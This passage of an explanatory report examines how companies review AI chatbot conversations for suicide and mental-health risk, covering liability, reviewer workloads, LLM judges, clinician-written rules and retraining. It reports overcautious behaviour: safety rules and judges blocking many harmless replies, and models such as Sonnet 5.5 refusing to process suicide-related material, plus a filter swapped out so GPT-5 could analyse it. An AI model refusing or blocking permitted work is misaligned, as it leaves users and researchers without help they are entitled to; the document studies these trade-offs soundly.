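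A company's records of safe behaviour can also help its opponents. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, IT之家 reports. Those numbers support its claim that the safeguards worked, but the families could also use them to argue that the company had about 1,800 chances to notice her.

Even so, refusing to review conversations is a poor defence. The Tumbler Ridge families' product-defect claim doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have read the conversations. California and New York already require some companies to have procedures for suicidal users. A company that switches off review after its own tests have found dangerous replies might struggle to convince a jury that it didn't know of the danger. The people whom review would have helped are also worse off, whatever happens in court.

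정 recommends that the company decide, before it detects anything, what evidence justifies a report and who makes the decision, and that it keep a record of the reasons that nobody can alter later. Such a record might show who decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies it.

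The liability argument against review is strongest when a company advertises review but doesn't staff it. If an app tells users that experts monitor every conversation for safety, some may rely on that and not call anyone else, and US courts can hold a company responsible for carelessly performing a service it chose to provide. A company can reduce this risk by describing its review accurately, including the hours when nobody is reading. Each reviewer also needs a way to reach someone with the authority to act. If a psychologist marks the lithium message as urgent in a spreadsheet that nobody opens until Tuesday, the warning does little to help the woman and leaves a dated record that the company received it.

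## Dividing the queue among software, generalists and experts

How soon someone opens the lithium flag depends mostly on how many other flags are waiting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 560,000 people, and the two groups probably overlap. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer figures, since NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used these in September.

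Reviewing one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 reviewers each reading for 40 hours. If the company limited each reviewer to four hours of distressing material a day, it would need 10,000. Pay rates for people who review AI transcripts are hard to find, but Cecil and Freedman's rates for checking medical answers allow a rough estimate. A week's reading would cost $6 million at their rate of $30 an hour for fact-checkers, and $26 million at their rate of $130 an hour for general practitioners.

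Even these figures assume that software finds exactly the right 1.2 million people. With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it would flag about 1.1 million of them along with 16 million others, and OpenAI would need about 71,000 full-time readers. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to screening for a rare disease. It also warns that its estimates could change substantially as it refines its definitions.

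A company the size of OpenAI can't have a person read every flag, so software will make most of the decisions. OpenAI keeps one of its queues short by reviewing possible suicide risk for its Trusted Contact feature only when the user has set the feature up. Who gets this review therefore depends as much on who planned ahead as on who is in danger, and NPR points out that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult.

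### Generalists before clinicians

A smaller deployer has more choice. In the hypothetical assistant's 100,000 conversations, 200 contained real concerns. The software flagged 2,176 conversations, including 180 of those 200. Clinicians would need about 363 hours to review every flagged conversation at ten minutes each.

Suppose instead that generalists read everything first, at three minutes each. They recognise 80% of the real concerns and correctly close 90% of the harmless flags. Clinicians then read what the generalists pass on:

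- generalists' reading time: 2,176 × 3 minutes = 109 hours
- real concerns passed on: 180 × 0.8 = 144
- harmless conversations passed on: 1,996 × 0.1 = 200
- clinicians' reading time: 344 × 10 minutes = 57 hours

The clinicians save 306 hours, but the generalists close 36 real concerns that the clinicians would otherwise have seen. The software had already missed 20, so 144 of the original 200 reach the clinicians.

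All of these rates are assumptions, including the generous assumption that clinicians never make mistakes. The rows of the table differ in how readily the first readers pass a flag on. The last row uses the accuracy of the 2018 crowdworkers, who passed on 88% of the forum users whom experts put at moderate or severe risk and 37% of the rest. Costs use the same $30 and $130 rates.

| First reader | Real concerns passed on | Harmless flags closed | Clinician hours | Total cost | Real concerns lost |
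|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clinicians read everything | All | None | 363 | $47,000 | 0 |
| Generalists | 80% | 90% | 57 | $11,000 | 36 |
| Generalists who pass on anything doubtful | 95% | 80% | 95 | $16,000 | 9 |
| Readers as accurate as the 2018 crowd | 88% | 63% | 150 | $23,000 | 22 |

Having ordinary generalists review first saves about $36,000, or roughly $1,000 for each real concern they close by mistake. Asking them to escalate anything doubtful costs about $5,000 more and catches 27 of those concerns, at around $180 each. If generalists can recognise 95% of the real concerns this way, the deployer should accept the extra cost. But if they recognise only 60%, as Chi and colleagues' lay readers did with endorsement, they will close 72 by mistake.

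The calculation also doesn't show which concerns generalists miss. The 36 are probably conversations like the lithium message, which any generalist with the same instructions would close. A second generalist would catch most of them only if the misses were random. A deployer can catch some of these conversations by listing topics that generalists may not close alone, such as a stopped medication or a belief that strangers are sending signals. The screening criteria in hospital record review work similarly.

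Passing a conversation from a generalist to an expert also adds a second wait. A generalist who finds an explicit suicide plan at 1am shouldn't leave it for a clinician who starts at nine. She needs permission to send crisis resources and phone the clinician on call, even though the clinician may later decide that the alarm was false.

### Choosing the expert by topic

Software can also send a flag straight to a suitable expert. In a medical assistant, drug questions could go to a pharmacist and chest pain to a physician. In a legal assistant, eviction cases could go to a housing lawyer. Threats in either product could go to trust-and-safety staff. This avoids mistakes by a first reader, but it relies on the software to identify the topic correctly.

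Some messages are hard to assign to one topic. The lithium message could belong with medication, mania or suicide. Even when clinicians tested *SAFE-Teen* on simulated conversations, most of their disagreements were about whether a safety criterion applied at all. A deployer could send such a message to two queues, or let reviewers move it to another queue without losing its place.

Separate queues also use people less efficiently. On a given night, the pharmacist may have nothing to read while the psychologist has 30 flags. A small deployer might do better with a single queue reviewed by general clinicians, with a few specialists on call.

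Another option is to have two generalists read each flag and send a clinician only the ones they disagree about. The clinician would then never see a concern that both generalists missed. At the 80% and 90% rates, if the generalists' mistakes are unrelated, the clinician would get about 417 disputed flags, and both generalists would close only about 7 real concerns. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the clinician gets nothing to read and the pair miss the same 36 concerns as one generalist, at twice the cost.

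### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

Neither kind of reader sees the 20 real concerns that the software missed among the 97,824 unflagged conversations. The deployer can estimate the number of missed concerns only by having people read a random sample of those conversations.

If the true rate of missed concerns is *p*, the chance that *n* random reads find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the 0.5% limit for the Ash audit's 600 random reads. To rule out a rate above 0.015% with the same confidence, a clinician would have to read 20,000 random conversations and find no missed concerns. At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

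The 0.015% target is realistic because the Ash audit found three failures in 20,000 conversations. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their random sample of 600 could not detect rare kinds of failure. In the invented product, the software misses about one concern in every 4,900 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 600 has only a 12% chance of including a missed concern.

In the main example, a clinician finds nearly 100 times as many real concerns per hour by rereading flags that generalists have closed as by reading unflagged conversations. Generalists close 1,832 flags, of which 36 (2%) are real concerns. A clinician who rereads 150 of the closed flags at random, which takes 25 hours, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

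Conversations just below the software's threshold may also deserve extra attention. Stamatis and colleagues checked this group in their September batch, where the LLM judge had flagged 318 conversations on only one or two of its four runs. None was a failure, meaning a risk with neither a banner nor crisis resources. By the same rule, the true failure rate in that group is probably below 0.94%. The judge had flagged all three known failures on at least three runs, so the stricter December threshold would have sent all three to a psychologist.

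A deployer could divide its reading time among closed flags, near misses and everything else, then weight the results by the size of each group to estimate the total. It should keep reading some of everything else, since that is the only place to find a harm that nobody has thought to look for, such as the panic case. The deployer should also mix these conversations with flagged ones and hide which ones the software flagged, because a reader who knows the software has passed all of them will probably start to skim.

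### Language models as first readers

The cheapest way to do a first review is with another language model. The monitoring tool ASTRA is close to a best case for this approach. Szoke and colleagues had GPT-5 read each conversation in full and mark eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the assistant's. In a test on 100 conversations, it recognised all 21 users with signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms about self-harm in the other 79. Across all eight categories, however, it missed at least one problem in 16 conversations.

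The test is weak evidence of how ASTRA would perform in a real queue. Clinicians wrote the conversations, and about one in five contained signs of self-harm, roughly 100 times the rate in the invented product. With only 79 conversations to test for false alarms, the results are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 95% to 100% (no false alarms). At 95%, ASTRA would flag nearly 5,000 harmless conversations out of the invented 100,000, and about 4% of its flags would be real.

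The clinicians made about half of the problems subtle, which makes the test harder. But a clinician who invents a hint knows what other clinicians will recognise, and would probably not invent the Ash user's private code of shapes and colours. The human raters also worked from the same instructions as ASTRA, so their agreement with it partly shows that both could follow those instructions.

Small changes to those instructions may matter. After the first 50 conversations, the team added potential harm to minors to the instructions. ASTRA recognised 11 of 14 rude or otherwise inappropriate replies before the change and 6 of 11 afterwards. The drop could easily be chance, but it is a good reason to repeat the whole test after every edit. Szoke and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for real use.

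Software does worse at noticing what a reply leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could pick out medical answers that lacked something the patient needed. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed about what was missing only a quarter of the time. The three models tested, which included Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 Mini, are well behind today's best, so newer judges may do better.

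A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did fairly well in *SAFE-Teen*. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 that rated a reply, alpha was 0.66. That is respectable, but 58 judgments are too few to show which of the 22 criteria the model handles badly.

Other judges flag too many answers as unsafe. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge called 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while a majority of the physicians called only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge caught all eight, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 63%. The physicians needed checking too. The researchers excluded one physician's work on a second set because the physician had called 88% of those answers unsafe, compared with 6% in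 the first set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers.

Clinical knowledge can improve the software. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports F1 scores for detecting invented content and omissions in mental health chatbots' responses. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. LLM judges scored 0.17, and an individual human annotator scored 0.54. Conventional machine learning with features based on clinical knowledge scored 0.72 on invented content and 0.64 on omissions.

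A model may also refuse to process the material. Szoke and colleagues had to replace Microsoft's default content filter so that GPT-5 could process conversations about suicide and violence. The SAFE-Teen researchers switched to an older model for one analysis because Sonnet 5.5 refused to process the chatbots' reasoning. In a live queue, a refusal should send the conversation to a person, because a system that treats a missing verdict as "no risk found" would close some of the most disturbing conversations without human review.

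A deployer can reasonably use an LLM judge to look for users in danger and to decide which flags people read first. The evidence is too weak to justify letting it close flags about the quality of a reply.

### Rules that clinicians write

Clinicians can write criteria for software to apply when there are too many conversations for them to read, such as 100,000 a week. Clinicians helped develop SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review, and software then applied the criteria to 32,555 simulated conversations. Reading those conversations at ten minutes each would have taken a clinician about 5,400 hours.

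Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, gave clinicians more control over the rules. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four checks for a chatbot's replies:

- If the user is in crisis or discusses self-harm, the reply must include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.
- If the user's distress or impairment is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
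- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- If the user discusses self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target, such as a calorie limit, or approve of the behaviour.

A language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply names a medication. A text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Ordinary code then applies the rules to these answers and either lets the reply through, adds a line recommending a professional, or replaces the reply. The researchers used a program that proves logical statements to confirm that the rules behaved as the clinicians intended.

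This makes mistakes easier to trace. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the full rules and asked it to judge each reply directly. It marked 55 replies as needing a crisis number, out of 65 that already had one. When they asked only whether the reply contained a recognised resource, the model answered yes for 54 of those 55. Narrow questions seem to help software as well as experts.

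The rules and the judge each missed 2 of the 13 replies that should have included a crisis number but didn't, but the rules raised more false alarms. On messages where the clinicians saw no need for a crisis number, the rules raised a false alarm 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the judge. In another group of 50 plainly harmless conversations, the rules blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4.

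If the model couldn't determine a fact, the system defaulted to the more dangerous answer. Defaulting to the harmless answer would have changed only 2 of the 294 outcomes in this comparison. This default mattered much more in a second test, on 500 prompts that sound risky but are mostly harmless. A revision that reflected the clinicians' decisions raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%, mainly because the team had also reworded the factual questions. Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged.

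| When a fact is uncertain | Replies unchanged | Referral line added | Replies blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the dangerous answer | 56 | 364 | 80 | 0 |
| Assume the harmless answer | 471 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 56 | 0 | 13 | 431 |

Sending every uncertain case to a person here would mean reviewing 431 of 500 conversations, which would take clinicians about 72 hours. The researchers showed the clinicians how much work the cautious setting required, and both clinicians chose to keep it. Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for users.

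Written rules also cover only the cases their writers anticipated. None of the four rules forbids congratulating a woman who has stopped her lithium. If the software couldn't determine how distressed she was, it would treat her distress as severe and add a line about seeing a professional below the congratulations. The man with panic attacks would probably get the same line below his apology to his sister. Clinicians who write rules therefore still need to read transcripts, especially randomly selected ones, to find missing rules.

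### Who decides when reviewers disagree

Lyu and colleagues' two clinicians rated 94 messages and differed in some way on 53. Before resolving any disagreements, they agreed that the more experienced clinician's label would stand. This settled 52 of the 53, and they resolved the other in a meeting. One clinician also gave written answers to four open questions about the rules, including whether self-injury without suicidal intent should require a crisis number.

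The rule is quick to apply, and nobody can change it halfway through to get a preferred answer. But it makes one person's judgment, including any repeated mistakes, the standard for more than half of the messages. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping the junior clinician's labels and repeating the analysis with them. No conclusion reversed, though one error rate changed by 9.8 percentage points. The Ash and ASTRA teams instead used a third reader, which takes longer but allows the junior reader's label to stand in some cases.

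Seniority makes less sense when reviewers come from different professions. A psychiatrist with 20 years' experience has no special claim to decide whether an account broke a usage rule. Experts help OpenAI with difficult cases of possible violence, but a person who helps may have no vote. A deployer could assign each decision to a role in advance, for example:

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
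|---|---|---|
| Is the user in danger? | Clinician on duty | A second clinician |
| Was the reply sound? | Expert in the field | Clinical or legal lead |
| Did the user break a rule? | Trust-and-safety reviewer | Appeals reviewer |
| Should the company contact someone? | Duty manager, after hearing from the clinician | A named executive, in writing |

Escalating a case should be easier than closing one. Any reader could send a case to the clinician, but only another clinician could lower a clinician's risk rating. An objection from one reader should lead only to a second reading, because a lone objection may well be mistaken.

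The executive's power to overrule matters most, as the allegations about Tumbler Ridge suggest. A company may have good reasons to reject a recommendation to call the police, for example if a clinician has misunderstood the law. If the executive has to write down the reason and sign it, the company can later check whether such decisions were sound and whether they all favoured avoiding publicity.

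A live queue also needs a default, set in advance, for when nobody replies. When Lyu and colleagues asked their clinicians about uncertain facts, they said beforehand that the cautious setting would remain if nobody answered. In a live queue, the clinician could, for instance, gain the authority to decide herself if the duty manager hasn't answered within 20 minutes.

### Getting findings into the model

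Closing a flag helps at most one user. To help later users, someone has to work out why the assistant congratulated the woman and tell someone who can fix the problem. Lyu and colleagues' system suggests a way to sort these findings. If the software got a fact wrong, the case goes to the engineers. If a rule fired in a situation it wasn't meant for, the case goes back to the clinicians. If every rule worked and the reply was still bad, the clinicians need to write a new rule or the model needs more training.

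Most deployers can't retrain the model because another company makes it. They can change its instructions, which takes minutes but has limits. SAFE-Teen tested 18 chatbots with instructions that said the user was a teenager and explained how to keep teenagers safe. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases that contained them. For problems like the lithium reply, the deployer would probably need the model provider's help. The deployer could send the provider an invented conversation with the same fault to protect the woman's privacy.

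OpenAI's process shows how a provider can use expert findings. More than 170 clinicians helped with its 2025 update through tasks such as writing ideal responses, rating the model's replies and advising on the approach. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad behaviour into detailed guides, which it used to train the model and measure the results. OpenAI says clinicians also influenced a later feature by advising when ChatGPT should write a short safety note about a conversation and how long it should consider that note in later conversations.

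The company estimated that the 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its guides by 65% to 80%. A model trained on a guide should do well on tests based on the same guide, even if the guide is wrong, so the clinicians' comparison is better evidence. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a provider that trains on individual clinicians' ratings will sometimes give the model contradictory feedback. The provider should settle disputes about policy before it collects the ratings.

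Ratings from non-clinicians can also counteract the clinicians' work. The contractors in Cox's report rate ChatGPT's replies to improve later models. If they favour warm, agreeable answers, as many lay readers do, they could reward the apology that kept the man with panic attacks at home. A clinician's objection would be outnumbered by thousands of approving scores. The provider could put the clinicians' guide ahead of the scores on topics it covers, and keep a set of clinician-written conversations out of training to test whether the model has learned what the clinicians intended.

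A fix can also cause new problems, as the jump from 6% to 16% of blocked replies showed. Before releasing a model that has learned to ask about stopped medication, the provider should test it on the lithium message and on harmless messages that resemble it. For example, the model should not give a crisis number to someone who writes that he finished his antibiotics on Sunday and feels great.
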